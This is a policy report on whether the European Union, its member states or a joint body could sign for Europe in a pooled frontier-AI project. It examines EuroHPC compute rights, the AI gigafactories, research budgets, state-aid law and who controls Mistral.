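# Who would represent Europe in pooling frontier AI: the European Union or its member states

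## What would a joint AI project ask of Europe, and who could answer?

A small number of companies, most of them American, build the most capable AI systems. Since about 2023, researchers have published proposals for governments to pool some of this work by placing AI laboratories, computing power, money or models under their shared control in one project. Each participant would have to sign an agreement and then deliver what it promised. It is obvious who would sign for the United States or China, but not for Europe, because the power to sign and the things worth promising lie partly with the European Union, partly with its member countries and partly with private companies.

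### The Union and its member states

The European Union is an association of 27 countries, its member states. It is also a legal person, so it can own property, spend money and sign treaties in its own name. It has only the powers the member states gave it in its founding treaties, and the member states keep their own budgets, armies and foreign ministries.

The European Commission, the Union's executive, proposes laws, manages most of the Union's spending and usually negotiates with other countries on the Union's behalf. The Council consists of ministers from the 27 national governments, known in Brussels as "the capitals". It adopts laws, in most fields together with the elected European Parliament, and decides whether the Commission may open a negotiation and whether the Union signs the result. It usually votes by qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of member states representing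 at least 65% of the Union's population. Some subjects need unanimity.

In EU law, competence is the legal power to act in a field. The treaties give some competences, such as trade policy, to the Union alone, leave others to the member states, and divide the rest. A party to an international agreement is a state or organisation that takes on obligations under it and is responsible for carrying them out. When an agreement covers matters that belong to both levels, the Union and its member states often all become parties, making it a mixed agreement.

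The Union can also set up a joint undertaking, a separate legal body that runs a research programme or facility with states and companies as partners. The most important one for AI is EuroHPC. According to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it pools publicly owned supercomputers across member states and has been tasked since 2024 with offering them for AI training.

### How much Europe would bring

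Europe has a small share of the world's AI computing power, or compute. Compute is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, puts European capacity at about 123,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, roughly one-eleventh of the 1.4 million or so in the United States. If all confirmed and likely projects go ahead, it projects about 3.2 million in Europe by 2030 and at least 19.4 million in the United States. Europe would then have about a sixth of US capacity, but the absolute gap would be more than ten times as large as in 2026.

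*Compute Forecast*, by the scenario-writing project Europe 2031, assumes that Europe has roughly 5% of global AI compute, down from 6–7% in early 2025. China has about 11%, according to the data the project uses. Such counts differ a good deal in which chips they include, so comparing regions within one count is safer than comparing them across two.

The gap in finished models is even wider. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and two from Europe. The list is hand-picked, but the order of magnitude is hard to dispute. Only one of the two European models came from the Union, from France. The other came from the United Kingdom, which left the Union in 2020.

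Europe matters more further up the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML makes chip-manufacturing equipment that is currently irreplaceable, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). That gives Europe some bargaining power, though ASML is based in one member state.

These numbers explain why a joint project might appeal to Europeans. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by a group of independent experts, says Europe could secure frontier AI through guaranteed access to foreign systems or by building its own. It concentrates on access, because a successful European frontier project would be extremely expensive. A joint project would be a third option, in which Europe would bear part of the cost and have part of the control.

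### What the published designs assume about Europe

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the model cited most often. European governments founded it in 1954 to build machines that no single country could afford. An analysis by Chatham House, a London policy institute, considers a similar laboratory for AI safety research. CERN's council gives each member state two delegates and one vote, and decides by simple majority. Chatham House thinks these rules could serve as a template because they make it harder for one state or a large company to capture the institution. The analysis does not discuss a European seat, but if a global project copied the rules literally, the Union's members could hold 27 votes and the United States one.

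Washington seems unlikely to agree to that. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects such voting schemes to end in gridlock or in defeats for the American government. Belfield also considers CERN a poor guide because particle physics has few military uses, while a frontier AI model is a strategic asset and a target for spies. Belfield instead proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and Western companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. Allies bought into that programme at one of three tiers, which determined how much technology they received, which subcontracts they could bid for and how early they got access. Britain, the Netherlands, Denmark and Norway took part as individual states. In the AI version, Washington would notify or consult its allies before making decisions, and their real leverage would be the threat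 to leave.

Belfield is inconsistent about who the European allies are. One passage lists "the UK and EU", while another, on which states would jointly invest, lists "some EU/NATO allies like the Netherlands or France". The second is more concrete and implies several national seats.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) makes a more drastic proposal. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can. The consortium would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban everyone else from trying. Powerful states such as the United States and China could champion it, and other countries could join by treaty. The proposal refers throughout to signatory countries and doesn't mention the Union or a European seat. It distinguishes between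 broad participation in the ban and narrow participation in the research, so a European country could accept all of the restrictions and still have few of its scientists working on the research.

Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network, is a commercial precedent. Under its 1964 agreements, the United States began with 60.1% of the votes. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5%, and Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so some European governments had to agree. On budgets, contracts and launches, however, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock, which those three countries could meet without European votes. European governments had negotiated as a bloc to improve their terms, according to Forethought, but the European signatories were nations.

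A later note from the same research group, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), turns this history into a draft treaty. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Germany, the last four because of their place in the chip supply chain. The EU appears only among those the founders would invite afterwards, alongside China, and France is not named. Votes would follow shareholding: 52% for the United States, 15% for the other eight founders together, 10% for countries that abide by the rules, and 23% for later buyers. Major decisions would require a two-thirds majority, which the founders' combined 67% just meets, so if they agreed they could outvote the EU and every other later member.

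Oddly, the draft lets any "economic area" buy shares but reserves votes for countries. It leaves open whether the Union would count as a country, and on a strict reading the Union could buy shares and have no vote. The wording deserves little weight because, according to the note itself, its specifics are almost certainly off. Still, this is the only one of the four designs that gives the Union a defined place, though a junior one.

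Proposals to restrain AI development have similar implications. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would start with an executive council of only the United States and China, and would keep the number of parties low so that the agreement could respond quickly. Other states with particular leverage might join later, but the council would have little room for several European members. A shared laboratory could follow such a halt in development. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) lists one among the possible conditions for relaxing the limits, but warns that it might become powerful compared with any single signatory.

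Europe has a larger role in plans that leave the United States out. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) urges "bridge powers", meaning mid-sized economies with real AI capabilities, to act together before their disadvantages become harder to overcome. Belfield treats an allied project without the United States as a second-best option and a bargaining chip, and such a project could be built around a European "CERN for AI".

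None of these researchers' proposals is a government's negotiating position. They do not mention a European seat, which suggests that the people drafting such projects will think in terms of states unless Europeans ask for something else. The omission is not evidence about whether a European seat is legally possible.

### Five things a party would have to deliver

Although the designs disagree about membership, they ask for much the same things.

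Compute is the easiest contribution to verify. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out that large clusters of chips are detectable, that their owners can exclude other users, and that computing power is simple to measure. Partners can therefore check a promise of compute, and only someone who controls the machines can make one. Proposals differ on where the compute should be. Belfield would put the main cluster in the United States, partly because spreading a training run over several sites is less efficient: in one experiment a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train that way. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele are more hopeful. They find that techniques for training across distant data centres have matured rapidly since 2023 and could turn Europe's scattered clusters into one usable resource, benefiting more of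 the member states that host them, though the techniques add no chips. Forethought would place half the project's compute in the United States and half in other founding countries, and would give the leaders of every founding member a switch to shut the data centres down.

Belfield calculates that, if past growth continues, a training run possible by 2030 would need tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips, five gigawatts of electricity and hundreds of billions of dollars of cumulative investment. Governments would probably borrow their share. Whoever represented Europe would therefore need the authority to commit funds for many years, and perhaps to take on debt, before anyone knew whether the project would work.

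A project would also need a laboratory's staff and models, and governments do not own most laboratories. Chatham House's proposed safety laboratory would need privileged access to companies' most advanced models and their training data. Forethought proposes contracting the development work to one or more existing companies. Belfield imagines that, if a pilot went well, the remaining private and national frontier projects would eventually merge into the partnership. For Europe, the question is who could commit a private company such as France's Mistral to a project, and whether a government's backing would be enough.

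A joint project would also ask its members to enforce common rules. Hausenloy and colleagues would have each signatory order cloud providers on its territory to block training runs above a set size, and suggested a limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4, released in 2023, had already used about twenty times that. Forethought's limit is a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷, and members could exceed it only with the project's approval and under its oversight. Under either proposal, a party must be able to make laws for companies and enforce them. Forethought would also exclude from AI-related trade any country that refuses the rules. If Germany and the Netherlands were founding members without the Union, they could not carry out that part, because trade policy belongs exclusively to the Union.

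The need to protect secrets, however, favours the member states. Hausenloy and colleagues want strict background checks, monitoring of scientists' private lives, and prison for leakers. Belfield would have the American national security community guard the clusters, and takes existing intelligence partnerships as proof that allies can earn such trust. Forethought chose the five English-speaking countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance as founders for this reason. It would also encrypt the finished model and divide it among the founding members, so that nobody could use it unless two-thirds of them agreed. These arrangements depend on states with security services that can vet people, and the Union's treaties leave national security to the member states.

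### Who could speak for Europe

The Union is the obvious candidate if the other side wants to sign with a single party. It can make trade commitments that no member state can make alone, and its laws apply in all 27. But it has no frontier laboratory of its own to offer and no national intelligence service to support it.

One large member state, most plausibly France or Germany, could offer security clearances, a national budget and a close relationship with domestic companies. But it would represent only itself, and the other 26 governments would have no obligation to supply anything.

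A group of member states could bring more. Seven of them launched the European Future AI Initiative with the Commission, a joint research laboratory which the Élysée announced on 2 December in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The laboratory will have initial funding of over €1 billion and should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. By comparison, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the largest American technology companies to spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026.

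The remaining candidate is a joint body with its own legal personality, either a joint undertaking under Union law or a new organisation under a separate treaty. Governments and companies could assign it machines, money and staff, and it could promise others only what they had assigned.

The United Kingdom, Switzerland and Norway are also part of Europe but outside the Union, so an agreement signed by the Union would not bind them. Each could contribute something useful to a project. Britain has AI talent and long-standing intelligence ties with Washington, which is why both Belfield's and Forethought's designs name it. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per head in the world, by Stanford HAI's count. Scandinavia has cheap and plentiful energy for data centres, and Norway has experience as an F-35 partner. A group of states or a treaty organisation could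 admit all three as full members, whereas the Union could only sign agreements with them.

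## Who controls Europe's public AI compute and research money?

Norway and several other countries outside the Union already share supercomputers with it through EuroHPC, the joint undertaking that buys the machines. Under EuroHPC's founding regulation of 2021, its members are the Union, all 27 member states, Iceland and Norway. Switzerland, Turkey, Montenegro and North Macedonia may also be members if they join the Union's funding programmes. The regulation calls the member countries "participating states". EuroHPC is a legal person based in Luxembourg that can own machines and sign contracts. It expires at the end of 2033.

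EuroHPC owns Europe's largest public AI machines, but the right to use them depends on who funded them, and at least half of the funding is national. It therefore controls much less compute than it owns, so it is less ready to represent Europe in pooling compute than its ownership suggests.

### How EuroHPC buys and shares a machine

EuroHPC starts the process of buying a machine by looking for a host. Its Governing Board, on which the Commission and each participating state have one representative, invites computing centres to apply. The centre must be in a member state, so Norway can help pay for a machine but cannot host one. It must also show that its government, or a group of governments, will cover the costs that the Union doesn't. EuroHPC and the winning centre then sign a hosting agreement that sets service levels, liability and the method for counting hours. EuroHPC looks for a supplier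 only after signing this agreement. The centre then runs the machine.

The Union's share of the cost depends on the class of machine. A 2024 amendment, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2024)29*, added the class designed for AI.

| Class of machine | Most the Union may pay | Owner | Union's maximum share of hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-end (at least 10¹⁸ operations a second) | 50% of purchase and running costs | EuroHPC | 50% |
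| AI-optimised | 50% of purchase and running costs | EuroHPC | 50% |
| Mid-range | 35% of purchase and running costs | EuroHPC jointly with the host country or countries | 35% |
| Industrial-grade | 35% of purchase costs | EuroHPC, alone or with a group of companies | 35% |

Within these limits, the Union's access time is proportional to what it paid. For the publicly funded classes, the host country gets the remaining hours. If several countries share the hosting, they agree among themselves how to divide those hours, and the Union has no say. Other participating states can buy in later if the Commission agrees, but their hours come out of the national share, because the law protects the Union's percentage.

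EuroHPC's ownership of the machine matters less than one might expect. The Board may transfer an AI-optimised machine to the host centre for its residual value, sell it or scrap it, but no sooner than five years after it passes its acceptance test. Until then EuroHPC owns the machine but isn't liable for damage the host causes in running it. A foreign partner that lost a month of training through the host's mistake could not recover the loss from EuroHPC.

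Voting is more complicated. The Commission casts the Union's votes, which are half of the total and can't be split. How the other half divides depends on the decision:

- On general matters, including the rules for using the Union's hours, participating states have equal votes. A decision needs the Union and at least half of the states' votes.
- On purchasing plans and the choice of host, only member states vote alongside the Union. A decision needs the Union and a qualified majority of those states.
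- On tenders for a particular machine and on transferring its ownership, the states' votes are proportional to what they contributed to it. A decision needs 75% of all votes.

The Commission can therefore block any of these decisions but can't make any of them alone. Under the 75% rule, it needs the support of countries that supplied half of the national contribution. A government that pays the whole national share of a machine can veto the tender and any later transfer. Germany paid the whole national share for JUPITER, the first European machine in the high-end class.

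### What LUMI-AI could offer a joint project

LUMI-AI, a supercomputer planned for Kajaani in Finland, is a good test case because it has seven funders. EuroHPC JU (2026) announced on 31 August that the French company Bull will supply, install and maintain it for €387.8 million, and that users should get access in 2027. EuroHPC pays half from the Union's Digital Europe programme, and Finland, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland pay the other half. EuroHPC owns the whole machine, according to *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond* by CSC, the Finnish host centre. EuroHPC and the six countries will allocate computing time in line with their investments.

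Each side thus contributes €193.9 million. If the machine ran for all 8,760 hours of the year and the two sides also split the running costs equally, each would control 4,380 hours of the full machine. The Union could promise all of its hours to an outside project, while Finland could promise only its own part of the other 4,380. A country that put up a tenth of the six countries' money, and received time in proportion, would have 438 hours a year, or about 18 days.

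The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), a note to national governments, puts the largest AI-factory machines at 25,000 advanced chips. One such machine could supply at most 219 million GPU-hours a year, and the Union's half would be about 110 million. If each chip matched an Nvidia H100 and training used 40% of its peak speed, the Union's half would yield roughly 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. That is about eight times Belfield's figure for training GPT-4, but only a sixth of the threshold above which Forethought's draft treaty would require a project to get approval. Newer chips are faster, so the real number could be several times higher, but the Union's half of one machine would still be a modest contribution to a frontier project.

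Pooling these computing hours would also leave fewer for existing users. EuroHPC officials say demand for AI computing exceeds what they can supply, according to Marchandon's Reuters report, *EU orders AI supercomputer from Bull as demand exceeds capacity*. EuroHPC designed LUMI-AI primarily for start-ups and small companies. The smaller funders joined for their own users, as the title of *Estonia Secures Continued Access to World-Class Supercomputing Through Next-Generation LUMI* (2026), from UT HPC, the University of Tartu's computing centre, shows. A government that paid to join for that reason would have to explain to its scientists why it was giving the hours away.

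The Governing Board would have to decide who may use the Union's half before the Union could promise it. On machines acquired after 2020, the Union's hours are open to users in member states and in countries associated with Horizon Europe, the Union's research programme, or with Digital Europe. The Board can also grant time to international organisations and to users from other countries "in duly justified cases", taking the Union's interests into account. So under existing law, a joint AI project with its own treaty or an American laboratory could receive Union hours if the Commission and enough participating states agreed.

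The Union has one faster route, which is to request direct access from EuroHPC's executive director. The director must grant it for emergencies and for cases the Union considers essential to its security and defence, under conditions the Board has set. The Commission might argue that a joint frontier project qualifies. But the clause was written largely with crises in mind, so using it for months of training would be a stretch, and the host countries would probably object.

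Secrecy is a harder problem because users, except small companies doing their own innovation, must take an open-science approach to sharing what they learn on the machines. The Board writes the detailed rules and so has some discretion, but a project that encrypts its models and vets its staff would be hard to reconcile with that duty and would probably need an amendment. Military relevance is less of an obstacle than it was, because in January 2026 the Council deleted the 2021 regulation's instruction that EuroHPC focus on civilian applications.

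The six countries can agree on how to divide their hours without a Board vote. The general rule still applies that these machines primarily serve publicly funded research, public administration and innovation by smaller companies. "Primarily" allows some other use, but handing over the whole machine for several years would plainly exceed it. The Council would have to amend the regulation to allow that, by qualified majority and after consulting the European Parliament.

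*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026) allows a member state to give EuroHPC some of its time on a machine through an administrative arrangement, and that time then counts as the Union's. If enough governments did this, EuroHPC could control most of a machine's time. They have little reason to do so at present, since the donated hours don't count towards their contributions and must go primarily to start-ups and small companies. But the legal mechanism already exists, and changing the purpose of the hours would be a smaller step than creating a new institution.

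### AI gigafactories

The AI factories are service centres attached to machines like LUMI-AI, and they help small companies train and adapt models free of charge. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* lists 19 factories and 13 smaller "antennas", some of which are in Switzerland, Serbia and the United Kingdom. The Council says even the most advanced factories will mainly be able to develop middle-range models.

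The Union also wants gigafactories, each with at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the most powerful AI factories. The Council's 2025 note estimated the cost at €3–5 billion per site, too much for the old arrangement in which public money pays for nearly everything. Regulation 2026/150 therefore lets companies build and run the sites, with governments as minority partners.

The Union may pay up to 17% of the investment in a site's computing equipment, and one or more participating states must at least match it. A consortium of companies and other investors covers the rest, as well as all the running costs. Under the regulation, EuroHPC can either contribute to the investment and own the corresponding part of the equipment for at least five years, or guarantee to buy computing time of the same value. Either way, the Union and the participating states receive access time in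 proportion to what they pay.

A site with 100,000 chips could produce 876 million GPU-hours a year. If the Union contributed the maximum and the participating states matched it, the Union would get 149 million of those hours, the states another 149 million, and the consortium 578 million. The Union's share would be only about a third larger than its half of a 25,000-chip machine, although the site is four times the size. Most of the new capacity would belong to companies, and an outside project would have to buy it from them or persuade them to join.

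The governments would still keep a veto over some of those companies' dealings. Each gigafactory will have a public body made up of the Commission and the states that fund it. The consortium needs this body's prior approval for any access agreement with a foreign entity that might raise concerns about the Union's security or autonomy, for any change of ultimate control, and for moving critical assets out of the Union. When EuroHPC's Board decides matters relating to this body, the funding states vote in proportion to their contributions, and the threshold is again 75%. Public funders who provide perhaps a third of the investment could therefore stop a foreign laboratory from using the privately funded share of a gigafactory's computing capacity.

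The rules on suppliers and partners are looser. A chip or cloud supplier may join a consortium, subject to safeguards against conflicts of interest. A consortium without a supplier must choose one through a fair and open tender that takes account of supply-chain security. EuroHPC may negotiate framework contracts for scarce parts, such as AI processors, for the consortia to use. The company that legally represents the consortium must have its headquarters in the Union and be under European control, but the regulation doesn't require European chips. Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that the chips will be American. Washington will therefore have some influence over the sites despite the ownership rules.

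The regulation creates the AI Gigafactory Cooperation Agreement, which EuroHPC signs with a country outside the Union to settle whether that country's companies may join a consortium and use the sites. Companies from a signatory country are in principle exempt from the restrictions on other foreign companies. The scope is narrow, but the agreement lets a single European body make a deal about AI compute with another government without the Union or the member states signing separately.

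The European Parliament wanted a stricter law. In its resolution *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* (2025), adopted by 604 votes to 37, it asked for a minimum of 100,000 chips and for representatives free of conditions imposed by foreign law. It also wanted to exclude companies from countries outside EuroHPC unless the Commission made an exception. The final text includes none of these demands in that form. The Council could ignore them because Parliament only has a right to be consulted on joint undertakings.

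All the member states voted for the regulation on 16 January 2026, but ten attached a joint statement, which appears in the record of the vote, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026). The ten were France, Poland, Austria, Denmark, Czechia, Germany, Lithuania, Spain, the Netherlands and Sweden. They said they were fully committed to the gigafactories and did not intend to delay the law. But they objected that the Commission expected them to make binding commitments "within a matter of weeks" and had not shown them drafts of the joint procurement agreement, the call for bids or the hosting agreement. They asked for time to read these texts, and for gigafactories that met their own technical and security requirements and their preferred financing terms.

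These ten countries have about two-thirds of the Union's population, so they could easily have blocked the regulation. They voted for it, which suggests that they wanted the sites but mistrusted the Commission's handling of the contracts. Anyone negotiating for Europe in a larger AI project should expect the same reaction if the governments see the commitments only at the end.

### The call for seven sites

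EuroHPC finally launched the call on 30 July 2026. EuroHPC and the participating states that joined the procurement would buy computing time from up to seven gigafactories as an "anchor customer", according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Under this arrangement, the second of the two ways of paying, the Union will be a large customer of the gigafactories but won't own a share of their chips.

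The clause that lets EuroHPC's Board admit international organisations applies to machines that EuroHPC owns or co-owns. For gigafactories, the Union's computing hours are for users in member states and in countries associated with its funding programmes, while each hosting agreement sets the conditions for users from elsewhere. If the Union may want to lend its hours to a joint project later, it should write that option into the hosting agreements before signing them.

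The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* lists eighteen member states that had joined the procurement when it was published. They include eight of the ten states that wrote the January statement, all but Austria and the Netherlands. The Netherlands, home of ASML, is therefore outside the Union's largest joint purchase of AI compute.

*The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), by the European think tank Open Future, describes two lots in the call, one for four medium-sized sites with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and the other for three large sites with at least 100,000 each. If all seven were built, they would have at least 600,000 chips in total.

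Of the €30 billion headline budget, governments and the Union would supply €10 billion and private investors €20 billion, the German broadcaster DW (2026) reported. The public third fits the regulation, since two shares of 17% make 34%. But the only firm Union money is about €1 billion, which the states should match, and Open Future notes that anything more depends on the Union's next seven-year budget. If computing time were allocated in exact proportion to funding, €1 billion would buy the Union the use of about 20,000 of the 600,000 chips. That figure is rough, but it is much closer to what the Union could safely promise today than the 102,000 chips that a full 17% would bring.

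Open Future's later analysis, *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), describes the public contribution as guaranteed demand and calls the plan risky. The Commission now estimates that each site will cost at least €4–5 billion, more than the lower end of the Council's earlier range. Private investors therefore pay most of a rising cost, and they will want to sell most of the computing hours.

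Bids were originally due on 12 November. On 5 November, EuroHPC JU updated its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), moving the deadline for Lot 1, which covers up to four projects, to 4 February 2027 and keeping 3 December 2026 for Lot 2. It explained that all member states needed time to complete their budget procedures and submit financial commitments. Under the regulation, governments should have made their commitments before the call opened, but three months after the opening EuroHPC was still waiting for national budgets.

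Companies are still forming consortia. Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton announced a joint Nordic-Baltic bid in mid-November (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). When EuroHPC launched the call, it planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and expected the sites to start operating within 18 months of selection. The new deadline makes that timetable tight, but if it holds, a joint project could get its first computing time at a gigafactory in the second half of 2028.

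### Research budgets

Member states control research money even more than they control compute. The Union's Horizon Europe programme has about €93 billion for 2021 to 2027, or a little over €13 billion a year. National and regional governments in the Union budgeted about €128 billion for research and development in 2024, according to Eurostat, the Union's statistics office. That is nearly ten times Horizon Europe's annual budget. Germany alone budgeted roughly a third of the national total, about three times Horizon Europe's annual budget.

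Both budgets cover all kinds of research, from cancer to archaeology, not just AI. Most of the national money pays for universities and institutes, and no government could redirect it to a joint project. But a large new contribution would have to come from these budgets. If the Union moved a tenth of Horizon Europe into a frontier laboratory, it would raise about €1.3 billion a year. The member states could raise the same amount with 1% of their research budgets, but 27 governments and their parliaments would have to agree.

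The Union has an advantage in that a single authority manages its money for seven years at a time, and it uses that money to attract national funds. Regulation 2026/150 raised the Union's maximum contribution to EuroHPC from €3.1 billion to €4.1 billion, on condition that the participating states at least match it. Of the €4.1 billion, €1.7 billion comes from Horizon Europe and €2.1 billion from Digital Europe. If the states fail to pay, the Commission may cut or suspend the Union's part. Each participating state can also veto the use of its own contribution for applicants on its territory. EuroHPC's research budget therefore consists of a Union budget and separate national budgets, with a common selection procedure.

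Until 31 August 2026, governments could transfer unspent grants from the Recovery and Resilience Facility, the Union's pandemic recovery fund, to EuroHPC and count them as national contributions to a gigafactory. The Union had raised this money by borrowing, but once a government contributed it, the access time it bought would belong to that government. The labels "European" and "national" compute therefore describe who holds the rights, which isn't always who raised the funds.

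### The seven-year budget

A promise of EU money beyond 2027 depends on the next multiannual financial framework, the law that caps the Union's spending in each broad area for seven years. The Council must adopt it unanimously, and the European Parliament must consent by a majority of its members. One government can therefore hold up the whole framework, including money for AI, over a dispute about farm subsidies or regional aid. The Council and Parliament agree a budget each year within the caps, and the Council needs only a qualified majority to approve it. New sources of revenue are harder to obtain than new spending because every member state must ratify them.

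Negotiations on the EU's 2028–2034 budget began in July 2025, when the Commission proposed nearly €2 trillion, including €175 billion for Horizon Europe, almost twice the programme's current amount. National leaders aimed for an agreement by the end of 2026, so that the Council and Parliament could pass the laws for individual programmes in 2027. EuroHPC launched the gigafactory call before there was a deal and told bidders that most of the public money would come from the next budget. Bidders therefore have to plan for customers who don't yet know how much they can spend.

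If the governments fail to agree in time, the 2027 ceilings continue to apply. This prevents a shutdown but would not provide the increase that the gigafactories need. Spending programmes also need their own legal basis. EuroHPC, for example, must launch its calls by the end of 2027, or by the end of 2028 in justified cases, unless the Council changes its regulation. A foreign partner could rely on a ten-year funding promise from the Union for the first years, but the later funding would be conditional. National governments vote their budgets annually, so they are not obviously more reliable, although a single government can increase its contribution quickly without the agreement of the other 26.

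### State aid

But it can't always spend the increase as it likes. Unless an exemption applies or the Commission gives approval, EU law prohibits state aid, meaning public support that favours particular companies and distorts competition between member states. A government must notify the Commission of planned aid that no standing exemption covers, and wait for a decision before paying. The Commission can therefore block much national AI spending even where the Union contributes nothing. Under EuroHPC's founding regulation, national grants to companies in its research projects remain subject to these rules.

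Large cross-border projects have a special funding route, the "important project of common European interest", or IPCEI. Several governments, normally at least four, design a project together, and each finances participants in its own country. The Commission checks that the project addresses a market failure, that the aid is no larger than the funding gap private investors leave, and that the results benefit companies and countries beyond those receiving money. In 2023 it approved a cloud computing IPCEI that let seven member states spend up to €1.2 billion. IPCEI-AI, the AI project of September 2026, involves 19 countries and uses the same procedure.

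The 19 countries in this IPCEI have no shared budget for it. Each government selects its own companies, pays them from its own funds and remains responsible for the grant. The Commission's approval makes the payments lawful but does not entitle the Commission to spend the money or promise it to anyone. The 19 governments also could not simply redirect the money to an international laboratory, because the approval covers particular aid for particular work, and a substantial change requires a new notification.

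Public funding for a research organisation's non-economic work, such as independent research whose results it publishes, generally falls outside the state-aid rules, so governments could finance a public AI institute that does such work without waiting for the Commission. If the laboratory belonged to a company or sold access to its models, they would usually need an exemption or the Commission's approval first.

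## Who could commit Mistral and Europe's other AI labs?

Most of the people who train large models in Europe work for private companies, the best known of which is Mistral AI in Paris. No government or EU body owns enough of Mistral to commit it to a pooled project. France could block most foreign takeovers of the company and could, at great cost, take it over itself. The Commission can make Mistral follow the EU's AI law. Otherwise, Mistral would join a pooled project only if its founders wanted to.

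### Who owns Mistral

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in April 2023. When the company raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, it said the founders together kept majority control, AFP reported. Mensch, the chief executive, testified under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry in May 2026. Asked whether Americans could buy Mistral, he said that venture capital firms held less than 30% of it, that it turned buyers away and that it planned to go public eventually, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026).

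In September 2026 Mistral raised another €3 billion, at a valuation of more than €21 billion including the new money. Samsung Electronics led the round, and PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund co-led it. If the money bought only new shares, the round's investors received at most about 14% of the company, and existing holdings shrank by the same proportion. If the founders together had less than about 58% of the votes before the round, they could now have less than half, unless their shares carry extra votes. Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* names more than twenty investors but gives no percentages. Even without a majority, the founders would be hard to outvote, because the remaining votes are split among so many investors.

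Mistral's largest outside investor in 2025 was the Dutch company ASML, which paid €1.3 billion for about 11% of Mistral (ASML, 2025). According to Aruco, this made ASML the biggest shareholder after each of the founders. ASML also received a seat on Mistral's Strategic Committee, but the role is advisory, so it can't overrule the founders. The stake gives the Dutch government no say over Mistral, because ASML is a listed company that the Dutch state does not control.

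The American investors include the venture firms Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Lightspeed, and the chip designer Nvidia. Investors like these usually negotiate vetoes over a few matters, such as a sale of the company, in confidential agreements. If Mistral's investors have such vetoes, they could obstruct a transfer of its laboratory to an international project, but they couldn't order one.

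Bpifrance, France's public investment bank, has invested in Mistral since the first round in 2023. Its shareholders are the French state and Caisse des Dépôts, a public financial group (Bpifrance, 2026). Bpifrance kept the size of its first two investments confidential, according to Electron Libre's *The BPI’s opaque dual investment in Mistral AI*. Since ASML was the largest outside shareholder in 2025, Bpifrance must have held less than 11%. Mensch told the inquiry that Bpifrance had a seat on a board, but he appears to have meant the board of Campus IA, a giant data-centre project near Paris in which Mistral has a very small stake.

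Luxembourg became a direct shareholder in Mistral in September 2026, so a second member state now has money in the company. The Commission is linked to Mistral through the Scaleup Europe Fund, to which it has committed €1 billion of a planned €5 billion. The fund put publicly backed European capital at the front of the funding round, as Stanciuc (2026) stresses in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, but this did not give the Commission control. The private firm EQT chooses the investments on commercial grounds, and the fund's investors do not direct individual decisions, according to the European Innovation Council's *Scaleup Europe Fund*. If the fund supplied a third of the €3 billion raised, the Commission's indirect interest in Mistral would be about 1%.

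### What Mistral's customers have bought

In August 2026 five organisations agreed to buy computing time in data centres that Mistral has mostly not built yet. They were ASML, the travel-technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and Caisse des Dépôts. Each committed for around five years with no early exit, according to *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026). The contracts entitle them to use Mistral's computing products once the capacity exists, but give them no shares or votes.

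Stanciuc concludes that one of the five customers, Caisse des Dépôts, is the French state itself. It calls itself a public group (Caisse des Dépôts, 2026), but French law places it under Parliament's supervision, so a minister can't simply order it to give its hours away. It might choose to offer them to a joint project if its contract allowed a transfer. Those hours would be the easiest part of Mistral's capacity for a French public body to contribute, because it would already have paid for them.

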